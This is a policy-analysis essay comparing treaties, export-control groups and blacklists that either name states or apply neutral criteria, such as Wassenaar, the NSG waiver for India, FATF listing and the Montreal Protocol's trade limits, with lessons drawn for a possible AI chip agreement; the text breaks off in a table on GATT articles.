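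Equal duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention did not prevent serious breaches. Syria joined in 2013 under an American threat of force, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus. OPCW investigators later attributed further chemical attacks to its air force, and the members suspended its voting rights in 2021. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the next year Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

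The Chemical Weapons Convention's principles are general in Ruggie's sense, but large states have had more leeway in applying them. Russia and the United States both missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and the other members agreed to let them finish late. Any member may request a surprise inspection of another, but the US Congress authorised the president to refuse one on grounds of national security.

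### What else could explain the record

Two other treaties that impose equal duties make it harder to attribute states' compliance to equal treatment. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons for all its members, and the 1997 landmine convention does the same for anti-personnel mines.

| Treaty | How it sorts states | Outside inspectors | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919 | Names Germany | Until 1927 | Germany evaded it, then rejected it |
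| Washington, 1922 | Names five powers and gives each a tonnage | None | Japan ended it |
| NPT, 1968 | By a cut-off date | In non-nuclear states | North Korea left and built the bomb |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Same duties for all | None | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Same duties for all | In all members | Syria went on using gas |
| Landmines, 1997 | Same duties for all | None | Five members left |

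Treaties that set the same rules for every member have also been broken and abandoned. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention while it employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme that violated it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, left the landmine convention after giving notice in 2025. The NPT, which treats states unequally, has lost one member in its whole history.

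The landmine departures suggest that a weapon's military value affects whether states stay in a treaty. Those governments accepted the ban when they felt safe and left when they expected to need mines against an invasion. Poison gas has limited use against troops with masks, and most armies can do without it, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute. If the chemical convention has done well because armies did not much want gas, its success is weak evidence that a treaty could restrict technology that governments badly want.

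Military protection also affects whether states accept unequal treatment. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built nuclear weapons, but they accepted second-class status under the NPT while American forces defended them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil and joined the treaty in 1994. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States gave it assurances about its borders. The Arms Control Association contrasts these with NATO's treaty obligation to defend its members. Russia invaded despite its assurances, but Ukraine has stayed in the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan, the states that refused to join, had dangerous neighbours and no comparable guarantee.

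Powerful states also shape the terms. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* summarises Tobias Risse's finding that weaker states support arms control less when they have a major power as a rival. He attributes this to major powers escaping limits on their own weapons and placing heavier ones on their rivals. Equal wording does not remove that advantage. *Changing history* describes how sceptical states with strong militaries have weakened later agreements or found technical ways around them. The landmine campaigners avoided this by negotiating without the likely spoilers, but China, Russia and the United States never joined.

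Six treaties that differ in so many ways are too few to isolate the effect of equality. Kuhn (2022) observes that researchers know little about what makes arms control institutions resilient. The record does show that states have kept some unequal treaties and abandoned some equal ones.

### The case that inequality made the NPT work

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which did not divide states into permanent classes. Every country would have handed its dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The rules would have been equal, but only the Americans already knew how to build a bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible once the superpowers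 were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. They draw the same lesson for AI, that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

On this view, the nuclear powers would not have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty if it had treated states equally. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons imposes equal duties, and none of the more than seventy states that have joined it has nuclear weapons. An equal ban in 1968 would probably also have failed to attract the nuclear powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, the two governments best able to press or protect everyone else.

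The non-nuclear states also gained from the NPT, because most of them feared a neighbour getting nuclear weapons and the treaty treats neighbours alike on that point. Argentina and Brazil both abstained in 1968 and denounced the treaty as discriminatory for decades, but they agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants and joined the treaty later that decade. Graham and Shaw (1998) say one reason for the treaty's extension in 1995 was the belief that more nuclear-armed states would harm international security. A government can hold that belief and still resent the privileges of the five recognised nuclear states.

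An unequal treaty also needs less enforcement power than a closed club. *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance* (2013) distinguishes institutions that give members different rights from clubs that exclude some states, and argues that clubs need more enforcement power, such as control of the technology, to be effective. States outside a club have promised nothing, whereas non-nuclear states in the NPT have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to allow inspections.

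The argument is weakest for the states that matter most, those with the strongest motives to build nuclear weapons. The NPT failed to restrain them, and three built arsenals outside it. Nobody tried a less unequal bargain, such as the same two classes with a deadline for disarmament, so the treaty's defenders cannot show that the full inequality was necessary. They can show that most governments accepted a lower status when they had agreed to it themselves and expected it to make them safer, whereas Germany in 1919 had neither of these reasons to comply.

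## What changed when export control groups stopped naming their targets?

Unlike arms treaties, which restrict the states that sign them, export controls usually restrict outsiders. A group of suppliers agrees on what to withhold, and the buyers have no say. During the Cold War, the main group of this kind named the countries it was working against. Its successor promised in 1996 not to target any country, although it covers many of the same goods and exporters.

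### A committee with named enemies

Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep military technology from Communist countries. Its 17 final members were Japan, Australia and every NATO state except Iceland. It had no treaty. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of technical specifications for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government then wrote some version of these lists into its own law. A member that wanted to sell listed goods to the Soviet bloc or China needed the others' consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), this gave every member a veto over the others' exports, which in practice the United States used most often.

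When the targets were named, members knew whom the rules were for, but some members were still stricter than others. France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more interested in helping their exporters. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian state firm, Kongsberg, sold the Soviet Union milling machines and computer controls that could make quieter submarine propellers.

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Its members wanted Russia's help in keeping weapons from other countries, but it was awkward to ask for that help through a committee that still restricted trade with Russia. They agreed in November 1993 to disband it, and it closed in March 1994.

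### Four states that the text left out

In negotiations over a successor, the United States wanted to target Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Most of the other governments preferred a general aim of promoting security and stability, with each choosing its own targets, and the majority prevailed. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement (2001) promise in paragraph 4 of its founding text that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". But they agree in paragraph 3 to cooperate in keeping arms and sensitive goods from military users if "the behavior of a state is, or becomes, a cause for serious concern".

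The two paragraphs are compatible if the first rules out a status test and the second allows a conduct test. But paragraph 3 sets no standard of conduct. Its restrictions depend on whether the members are concerned, so a state cannot tell in advance what would trigger or end them.

In 1996 the members did have particular states in mind. In a speech that January, *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (Davis, 1996), Lynn Davis, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that all the participating countries had policies against supplying arms and sensitive technology for military purposes to four "pariah" countries, the same four the United States had wanted to name. The United States had insisted on these policies and would require them of new members too. The published criteria for joining mention effective export controls and support for non-proliferation agreements, but do not name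 the four countries.

Russia had to meet the unpublished condition. The United States opposed admitting Russia while it was selling weapons to Iran, but other CoCom members did not want to start the new group without Russia. In June 1995 Russia agreed to sign no new arms contracts with Iran. Members welcomed it and four of its former allies that September, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history. Russia renounced its agreement on Iran in 2000 but remained a member. China was not invited, and American officials cited its arms exports to Iran and Pakistan among the reasons.

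Much of the targeting therefore continued under the neutral text, through national policies and private bargains. Members did not have to publicly endorse America's list of enemies. But when Russia went back on its promise about Iran, it broke no clause naming that country, because the agreement had none.

### Losing the veto, gaining members

The members gave up their veto over each other's exports when they stopped naming targets, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes. Under Wassenaar, each government makes its own licensing decisions, so one may approve a sale that another has refused. For the more sensitive goods, the approving government need only notify the others within 60 days. American delegates proposed a ban on such undercutting in 1999, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

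The Arms Control Association reports that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have never agreed on which countries are "states of concern" or which sales are destabilising. CoCom's members argued over individual machines, but they agreed on which countries to target. Wassenaar's general aim let governments join without that agreement, and this has made the arrangement weaker.

The neutral approach did help with information sharing. The United States wanted members to report mainly on exports to unstable regions, but others objected to "targeting" particular places. The members agreed to report exports to all non-members instead. Davis said this would give the United States all the information a regional focus would have, and more. She was defending a compromise, but her reasoning is sound, because a buyer may route goods through a country that nobody had thought to watch.

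The Wassenaar Arrangement has grown from 28 member states to 42, including India, Mexico and South Africa. Non-members can also copy its lists of controlled goods without declaring anyone an enemy, and CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar ones.

### A member that can block the rest

Wassenaar's members decide by consensus and hold one plenary meeting a year. CSIS found that adding an item to the control lists can take up to three years, even under favourable conditions. Conditions have been far worse since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Western governments have been trying to keep military technology from Russia, which has a vote on the lists.

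The other members cannot easily remove Russia. The arrangement has no procedure for expulsion, and creating one would need Russia's agreement. Russia values its membership partly as a way to ensure that the arrangement is not directed against it, as promised in paragraph 4. Russia can also keep other countries out. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a document in which the Montenegrin government blames Russia for blocking Montenegro's entry even though the country meets the conditions.

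Members can still agree on less contentious matters. At the December 2025 plenary, they updated the entries for lasers, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

CoCom also worked by consensus, but the Soviet Union was not a member. The problem came from combining consensus with open membership, which neutral wording had made possible. An AI agreement that included both the United States and China would face the same problem if the parties could change its chip threshold only by consensus. Either country could then keep the threshold fixed while chips improved.

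### Wassenaar minus one

Many members have responded by adopting controls that Russia would not accept, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". During 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan and others placed national controls on technologies such as quantum computers and chip-making equipment. In September 2024 the United States created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries were eligible at first, though not for every technology. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports in *Dual-use and arms trade controls* that Russia's veto led a growing number of states, and the European Union, to adopt controls that members had discussed within Wassenaar.

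The EU needed a legal basis for controls that the international groups had not adopted. The European Commission may amend the common EU list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted, including in those groups, but it has no general power to add items on its own initiative. For *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the Commission relied on a notice from the member states that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Wassenaar had not adopted the controls, as Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) points out, and Cyprus, an EU member, does not belong to it. The Commission used the same kind of commitments for a second update, which added some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*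 (2026). The second update took effect in November 2026.

The "one" in the name is the state left out of the decision, and the controls generally name no target. The EU list requires a licence for every destination outside the Union. National lists do the same unless an entry specifies otherwise, according to *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026). Finland's list covers high-performance chips such as the graphics processors used for AI. European governments also have a diplomatic reason for neutral wording, as CSIS reports a fear among them that a new coalition would explicitly target China and provoke its leaders.

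Acting without Russia is faster but produces less uniform controls. More than half of EU states have controls beyond the common list, according to a European Parliament briefing covered in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). A company can therefore move goods to an EU country that does not control them and export them from there.

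### Why allied laws seldom single out a country

Paragraph 4 of the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text promises that the arrangement as a whole will not target any one country, but the same text leaves export decisions to national discretion. In a 2003 statement, reproduced in the arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), members also reserved the right to restrict exports for other reasons of public policy. A 2025 CSIS comparison of allied laws therefore goes too far when it cites paragraph 4 as evidence that Wassenaar "explicitly prohibits" controls that target one country. The United States has remained a member while applying chip controls specifically to China.

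The stronger constraint is that allies wrote their own laws around lists of goods that the international groups had agreed on. The usual legal question is therefore what an exporter is selling, and the destination matters mainly when officials decide on the licence. Under the dual-use regulation adopted by the European Union (2021), goods on the common list need a licence wherever they are going. A member state may add other goods on grounds of public security or human rights, and these controls may cover "all or certain destinations". The law leaves some room for a rule about one country, but gives the Union as a whole no ready way to impose one on chips. The Union could impose one through sanctions, but those need the agreement of all 27 governments.

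CSIS found that no ally had a China-wide control on advanced chips, apart from a partial exception in Taiwan. It attributed the gap to a lack of political will as well as to law, since the Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023 relied on powers that both governments already had.

The EU regulation does name countries when it makes trade easier. It requires a licence for every destination, but one general authorisation lets exporters ship most listed goods to a few trusted partners, including the United States and Japan, without applying for individual licences. Exporters face more paperwork when shipping to countries not on that list, although no clause is directed against those countries.

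### How embargoes bring the targets back

A "catch-all" is an end-use control on goods that appear on no list. In the 2003 statement, Wassenaar members agreed to require a licence for such goods if the destination is under an arms embargo and the authorities have told the exporter that the goods may be for a military end use. An exporter who already knows of a military use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence.

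Whoever imposes the embargo picks the target, as in the status-test draft of the chip clause. The UN Security Council cannot embargo China or Russia, because each can veto its resolutions. Wassenaar members may therefore also count regional embargoes that bind them or that they have chosen to follow. The EU regulation recognises embargoes imposed by a decision or common position of the EU's Council of ministers. But the EU's embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration by its leaders, so it is doubtful whether that embargo triggers the catch-all.

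Britain, which had left the EU, resolved this for itself on 19 May 2022 by adding China, Hong Kong and Macau to the list of embargoed destinations for its military end-use controls, according to the UK government's *NTE 2022/17* (2022). The notice stated that the extent of the partial arms embargo on China would not change. Exporters who had needed no licence for unlisted goods could now need one if the goods were for China's armed forces.

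This form of targeting would not stop an unlisted AI chip from reaching a commercial data centre in an embargoed country unless officials could connect the chip to a military use. Each member also defines "military end-use" for itself, so the same shipment may need a licence in one country but not in another.

### An exemption for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is the reverse case, a general rule with an exception for one named state. It formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use, but its guidelines did not name India. In 1992, its members agreed to sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states and to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear activities. India could not meet the inspection condition without opening its weapons plants.

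In 2005 the United States offered India civil nuclear trade, and on 6 September 2008 the NSG's members, then 45, waived the condition for India by name. In return, India had promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, admit inspectors to the civilian ones, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and not spread the technology for making bomb fuel. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to agree. They had wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested again, but the final text provided only for consultations.

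Critics, including Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, argued that the waiver rewarded a state for staying outside the NPT and that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. In 2009, Pakistan blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material and cited the Indian deal among its reasons. China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which, like India, fails the inspection test, and said that a contract signed before China joined the NSG covered them.

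Defenders of the exemption, including Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, thought India was better partly inside the system than wholly outside it. India did put more reactors under inspection, and it joined Wassenaar in 2017. It has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, but its moratorium began that year, a decade before the exemption. The developments critics cite also began before the exemption. China was already building reactors in Pakistan in the 1990s, and Pakistan had long objected to a production ban that would preserve India's lead in bomb material.

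The NSG could instead have opened the exemption to any state that met published conditions, as Pakistan wanted. Pakistan might still not have qualified, since the network run by its scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But it would have known what it had to do, and India's supporters would have had to defend their reasons as a rule for every state. China also wanted general criteria when India applied for full NSG membership in 2016. It blocked the application, insisting that the group first agree on criteria for all states outside the NPT.

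## Do sanctions and blacklists change the behaviour of those they name?

The UN Security Council has used both neutral and targeted rules against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Resolution 1540, from April 2004, gives every state the same duties and names none. Resolution 1718, from October 2006, names North Korea. Other bodies combine the two approaches by setting general criteria and listing those who meet them.

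### Two resolutions on the same weapons

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's Pakistani nuclear smuggling network. Pakistan held a seat on the Council at the time and was unlikely to vote for a text that condemned it. The resolution instead forbids all states to support non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and obliges them to outlaw such attempts, guard dangerous materials and control exports. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how a broader plan against proliferation narrowed into a code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept. Pakistan's ambassador told the Council that his country shared the resolution's central objective, and the vote was unanimous.

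All states must report to a committee on what they have done to implement the resolution, and more than 180 of the 193 UN members have sent at least one report. But the reports mostly describe laws on paper, and many states still have weak controls on biological materials. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) predicted that the resolution's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the committee and supportive governments could get it implemented worldwide. The committee offers advice and help, but governments that do little face no penalty. No terrorist group had obtained a nuclear weapon before 2004, so the fact that none appears to have done so since is weak evidence that the resolution works. Islamic State made mustard gas in Iraq and Syria, on territory where no government could enforce the required laws.

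The Security Council adopted resolution 1718 five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. It demanded that the country stop testing and give up its nuclear weapons, and it barred all states from selling it heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods. North Korea tested again in 2009, in 2013, twice in 2016 and in 2017. The Council responded with tighter sanctions, which did change the behaviour of other states. China, by far North Korea's largest customer, enforced the 2017 bans, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% the next year.

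North Korea lost most of its export income under sanctions but kept its weapons. It smuggled oil by transferring it between ships at sea, and the UN experts monitoring the sanctions suspected it of stealing about $3 billion in cryptocurrency between 2017 and 2023. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the experts' mandate. Any permanent member that stops supporting a targeted rule can veto monitoring that depends on the Security Council.

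The two records do not show that neutral wording works better, because the resolutions made very different demands. Most governments have no wish to arm terrorists, so resolution 1540 mainly required paperwork from them. Resolution 1718 required North Korea's government to give up the weapons that it believed kept it in power. Changing the wording of either resolution would probably have had little effect on how willing governments were to comply.

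### A businessman on a UN list

The Security Council also names individuals. In October 2001 its sanctions committee for al-Qaeda and the Taliban listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and every state then had to freeze his money. The European Union copied the listing into its own law within days. Nobody gave Kadi the reasons or a hearing, and he sued in the EU courts.

Kadi lost his first challenge in 2005. The judges held that reviewing the EU's regulation would mean reviewing the Security Council itself, which they could do only for breaches of the most basic norms of international law. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that it could not review the UN resolution but could review the EU regulation, which had to respect the same fundamental rights as any other EU law. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to effective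 judicial review and to property. The judges accepted that warning someone before the first freeze would let him move his money, but they required the authorities to give reasons soon after the freeze.

The court gave the EU three months to fix the listing. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, considered his reply and kept him on the list. He sued again and won in 2010. When the court rejected the final appeals in July 2013, it explained that a listing needs at least one reason that is specific enough to answer and supported by evidence. None of the reasons against Kadi met that standard. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012.

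The litigation also changed the UN's own procedure. In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review petitions from people on the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the Council. Most of the petitions decided have ended in removal, which suggests the list had contained many names the committee could not defend. People on the North Korea list have no ombudsperson and can only write to an office that passes their request to governments.

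Kadi relied on rights that EU law gives to individuals and companies, so an AI company could bring a similar challenge, but a state could not easily do so. If an agreement named a company in an annex and the EU put the annex into law, the company could demand the reasons, and governments would have to disclose enough evidence to satisfy a judge. Parties that rely on secret intelligence about a laboratory might find that hard.

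### One test, published names

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the fullest example of listing by criteria. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight drug-money laundering, and it now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members. Its standards are not legally binding, but regional bodies have committed some 200 economies to follow them.

The FATF's first blacklist, in 2000, relied openly on threats. Nershi (2021), in *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, recounts that the FATF published criteria in February, reviewed 29 jurisdictions and listed 15 of them in June. Members had countermeasures ready, ranging from warnings to banks to full economic sanctions. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama quickly met every demand. Ten others did enough to avoid sanctions, and only the Pacific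 island of Nauru did not.

The FATF replaced that system with the current one, which began publishing names in February 2010. A listing now follows these steps:

1. Assessors from other countries rate a country's laws, and how well they work, against the same standards that apply to everyone.
2. A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for listing.
3. It gets time to show progress.
4. If it makes too little, the FATF names it and publishes what it must fix.
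5. The FATF removes the country once it has carried out the plan.

The FATF puts most of the countries it names on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. It does not ask banks to apply extra checks to them, and it discourages cutting off whole classes of customers (FATF, 2026). In October 2026 the harsher "black list" still contained Iran and North Korea, against which the FATF calls for countermeasures, and Burma, for which it asks only for extra checks (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026).

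Unlike a treaty that names a state, the FATF's grey list has a published exit. Monaco entered the list in June 2024 and had substantially completed its action plan by mid-October 2026, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). Two weeks later the FATF removed it, along with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and at the same meeting warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

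### Eight times as likely to pass a law

Terrorist financing is an unusually good case for comparing a general duty with the same duty backed by public naming. Fewer than ten countries had made it a crime when al-Qaeda attacked the United States in September 2001. Later that month, the UN Security Council ordered every state to do so in resolution 1373. Many governments passed laws, but most had large gaps, and by 2009 only about 20 countries had strong ones. By 2015, after the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had begun publishing the names of countries with weak controls, more than 100 countries had strong laws.

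The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that the list caused this change because international banks moved resources away from listed states, which made it expensive for governments to delay. She tested this by comparing how soon listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws.

In a talk on the book that followed, Morse said that about 20 percent of the countries the FATF never listed already had strong laws in 2009, while none of the countries it later listed did. Five years on, the chance that a country had a strong law was about 25 percent for unlisted countries and almost 100 percent for listed ones. She also found that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt such a law. These figures are consistent if "eight times" refers to the rate at which countries adopted laws at any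 given moment. If 75 percent of unlisted countries had still not adopted one after five years, then at eight times the rate that share would be 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10 percent.

Countries that depended heavily on cross-border banking acted fastest, as her explanation predicts. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, took longer than some listed countries that had started with weaker laws. The gap between listed and unlisted countries is too large to dismiss as chance, but it doesn't show why the listed countries acted.

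### Market pressure or selection?

Banks have a plausible reason to avoid countries on the FATF list, because regulators fine them for failing to screen risky customers and the list is a simple way to identify those customers. Morse estimated that listing cut foreign banks' lending to a country by roughly 14 percent. The estimate used only ten of the 47 listed countries, because the others lacked data on at least one control variable. When all 47 are included, along with 88 countries that were never listed, the estimated fall is about 2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

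Newer work finds that FATF decisions do affect financial flows. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and separately estimated the change over the surrounding quarters. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging and developing economies and those more open to trade and capital. Earlier research cited in the paper found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments through the SWIFT banking network but sent about as many as before.

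Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 percent of the inflows lost to an FATF listing returned after delisting, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed. A state that reforms to get off the list therefore recovers only part of what it lost, even though the FATF keeps its promise to delist it. Similarly, a state that admits inspectors to regain access to AI chips could recover only part of its supply if its suppliers have found other customers in the meantime.

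Blacklisting may change a country's behaviour even without causing economic losses. Nershi compared each country on the first blacklist with a weighted average of similar unlisted countries. Over the following decade, a third of the countries in the sample had lower GDP per person than their comparison average. The poorer countries suffered almost no measurable harm, yet nearly every listed country had complied. Governments may have acted because they expected sanctions or feared that banks would leave. A threat that works through expectation needs little enforcement, but it may weaken if enough governments discover that little happens to those who ignore it.

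Selection is the more serious rival explanation. The FATF chose the countries with the worst laws, which had the most room to improve. It also sorts them by willingness, since the grey list is for countries that have committed to work with it and the black list is for those that do not cooperate. Some grey-listed governments might have passed a law without being listed. Iran and North Korea have remained on the black list for most of its existence. Comparing countries just above and just below the threshold for listing would reduce the bias from choosing countries with the worst laws, but not the bias from sorting them by willingness.

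A listed government also receives a plan specifying which law to pass. Some of the effect that Morse attributes to market pressure may come from these clear instructions, which would be an argument for publishing criteria with or without a list.

Passing a law does not by itself stop the crime. Morse reported that countries with comprehensive laws later suffered fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks, but she noted that governments worried about terrorism may also have been taking other measures. Nobody has good data on the amount of money laundering. An AI agreement that listed states for lacking a licensing law could likewise lead them to pass one without making their laboratories safer.

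### Yellow and red cards for fish

The European Union uses set criteria to blacklist countries over illegal fishing, and its law fixes the penalty. Since 2010 it has accepted imports of wild-caught fish only with a certificate from the state whose flag the boat flies. The European Commission checks whether countries outside the EU meet their duties under international law to prevent illegal fishing. If a country falls short, the Commission first holds private talks with it, then issues a public warning, known as a yellow card, with a list of reforms. If the country does not cooperate, the Commission gives it a red card. Once the EU's member governments confirm the listing, nobody may import fish caught by that country's boats into the EU.

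The Commission gave its first yellow cards to eight countries in November 2012:

| Country | What followed |
|---|---|
| Fiji, Togo, Vanuatu | Warning lifted in 2014 |
| Panama | Warning lifted in 2014; second yellow card in 2019 |
| Belize | Banned in 2014, cleared the same year |
| Guinea | Banned in 2014, cleared in 2016 |
| Sri Lanka | Banned in 2015, cleared in 2016 |
| Cambodia | Banned in 2014, still banned a decade later |

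Seven of the eight changed enough to satisfy the Commission, at least for a time. By 2024 it had warned 28 countries and gone on to ban only a handful of them. Thailand, a large seafood exporter, received a yellow card in April 2015. It rewrote its fishing law that year, required tracking devices on larger boats and set up port inspections, and the Commission lifted the card in January 2019. Thai lawmakers have since moved to relax parts of the law. This, like Panama's second card, suggests that compliance can weaken once the pressure ends.

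These counts lack the comparison group that Morse had, so they cannot show how many countries would have reformed without a card. They do suggest that market access matters, since Cambodia sold little fish to Europe and had little to lose from a ban. Most reforms also followed a warning alone, which supports the idea that governments respond to the expected penalty.

### Who stays off the lists

A general test is supposed to protect small states from arbitrary treatment, but critics say powerful states escape it. In the fishing scheme's first fifteen years, the Commission never gave a card to China, which has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet and a long record of illegal fishing. EU members do not receive cards, because the Commission polices them through other procedures.

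The FATF faces a similar complaint. *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024), a paper for a conference hosted by the central bank of the Bahamas, reports a "striking pattern" in which large, wealthy countries with white majorities receive more favourable assessments. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts only three Global North jurisdictions on the FATF's lists in 2025, and Bulgaria and Monaco have since come off. Yet rich countries also have serious lapses. In field experiments that Nershi cites, researchers posed as customers to see whether firms checked identities as the rules require. Compliance was 30 percent in the United States and 52 percent in Britain.

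Politics does not fully explain which countries are grey-listed. Zerden (2022) reviews Morse's book in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* and reports her finding that at least eighteen official US allies had appeared on the grey list. Turkey, a NATO member, and the United Arab Emirates were both on it when he wrote. A country can also meet the conditions for review but avoid listing because its financial sector is worth less than $5 billion, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *How to predict grey listing for money laundering failures*.

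A test of laws and institutions also favours governments that can afford many lawyers and supervisors. Biased assessors and real differences in administrative capacity would produce much the same list, and readers cannot tell the two apart from the ratings alone. A test based on results, such as how much criminal money passes through a country's banks, might make New York and London look worse.

Russia's treatment is harder to defend on technical grounds. Russia was on the first blacklist in 2000 and joined the FATF about three years later. Kirschenbaum and DeNardis described it as the most conspicuous source of illicit money entering European banks in recent years. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF barred it from leadership roles and, in February 2023, suspended its membership. But the blacklist still did not include Russia in October 2026.

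A blacklist can be blocked when it names powerful states, as the European Commission found in 2019. Using its own criteria for money-laundering risk, the Commission listed 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories. The US and Saudi governments protested, and within a month all 28 EU governments rejected the list. Publishing the criteria could not force those governments to accept the list, but it did let everyone see which names had drawn the objections.

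### Trading only with members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade with every state that stayed outside it, so its members did not have to choose which states to name. They agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, but worried that factories would move to countries that had not joined. The treaty's non-party measure therefore required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993, and later also imports of certain products containing CFCs.

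The rule names no state. It applies according to a state's status, which any state can change by joining. It also takes account of conduct, since members may exempt a non-member that shows it is keeping to the treaty's limits. No official has to decide which country deserves a penalty, so a powerful outsider has nobody to lobby to keep it off a list, though it can still ask for better terms of entry.

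Such a rule becomes stronger as membership grows. When few states have joined, an outsider can still sell to the other non-members and may gain from the ban. Once most buyers have joined, an outsider loses both customers and supplies. To ensure a large initial membership, the drafters delayed the treaty's entry into force until ratifying states accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed in 1987, and by 2009 every UN member had joined.

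It is hard to say how much of this the trade limits achieved. South Korea exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, and its decision to join in 1992 fits the theory well. China and India had large home markets and could make their own CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members agreed in London in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. Developing countries also had an extra ten years to comply. The threat of lost trade probably mattered most to exporters, and the fund probably mattered most to countries that could have managed without that trade.

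Chemical companies also developed substitutes for CFCs, which made joining cheaper for everyone. Under proposed AI agreements that borrow this kind of trade limit, states would be restricting something that has no substitute.

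## Does trade law treat neutral rules more favourably?

Most governments that restrict dangerous exports have also promised, in the GATT, not to restrict trade. This post-war trade treaty binds the more than 160 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A member that thinks another has broken the treaty can complain to a panel, usually of three trade experts. Either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, although that court has had no judges since 2020.

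Suppose State E, which makes most advanced chips, can write its export licence in one of two ways. Under a single-country licence, exporters need permission only for shipments to State A. Under a universal licence, they need permission for every destination. The example assumes that State A is a WTO member, because the GATT gives non-members no rights. A government could single out North Korea or Iran, which have never joined, without breaking the treaty.

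The universal licence avoids some breaches of the GATT but not all of them:

| GATT article | Licence for State A only | Licence for every destination |
|---|---|---|
| I: equal treatment of members | Breach | No breach if officials treat destinations alike |
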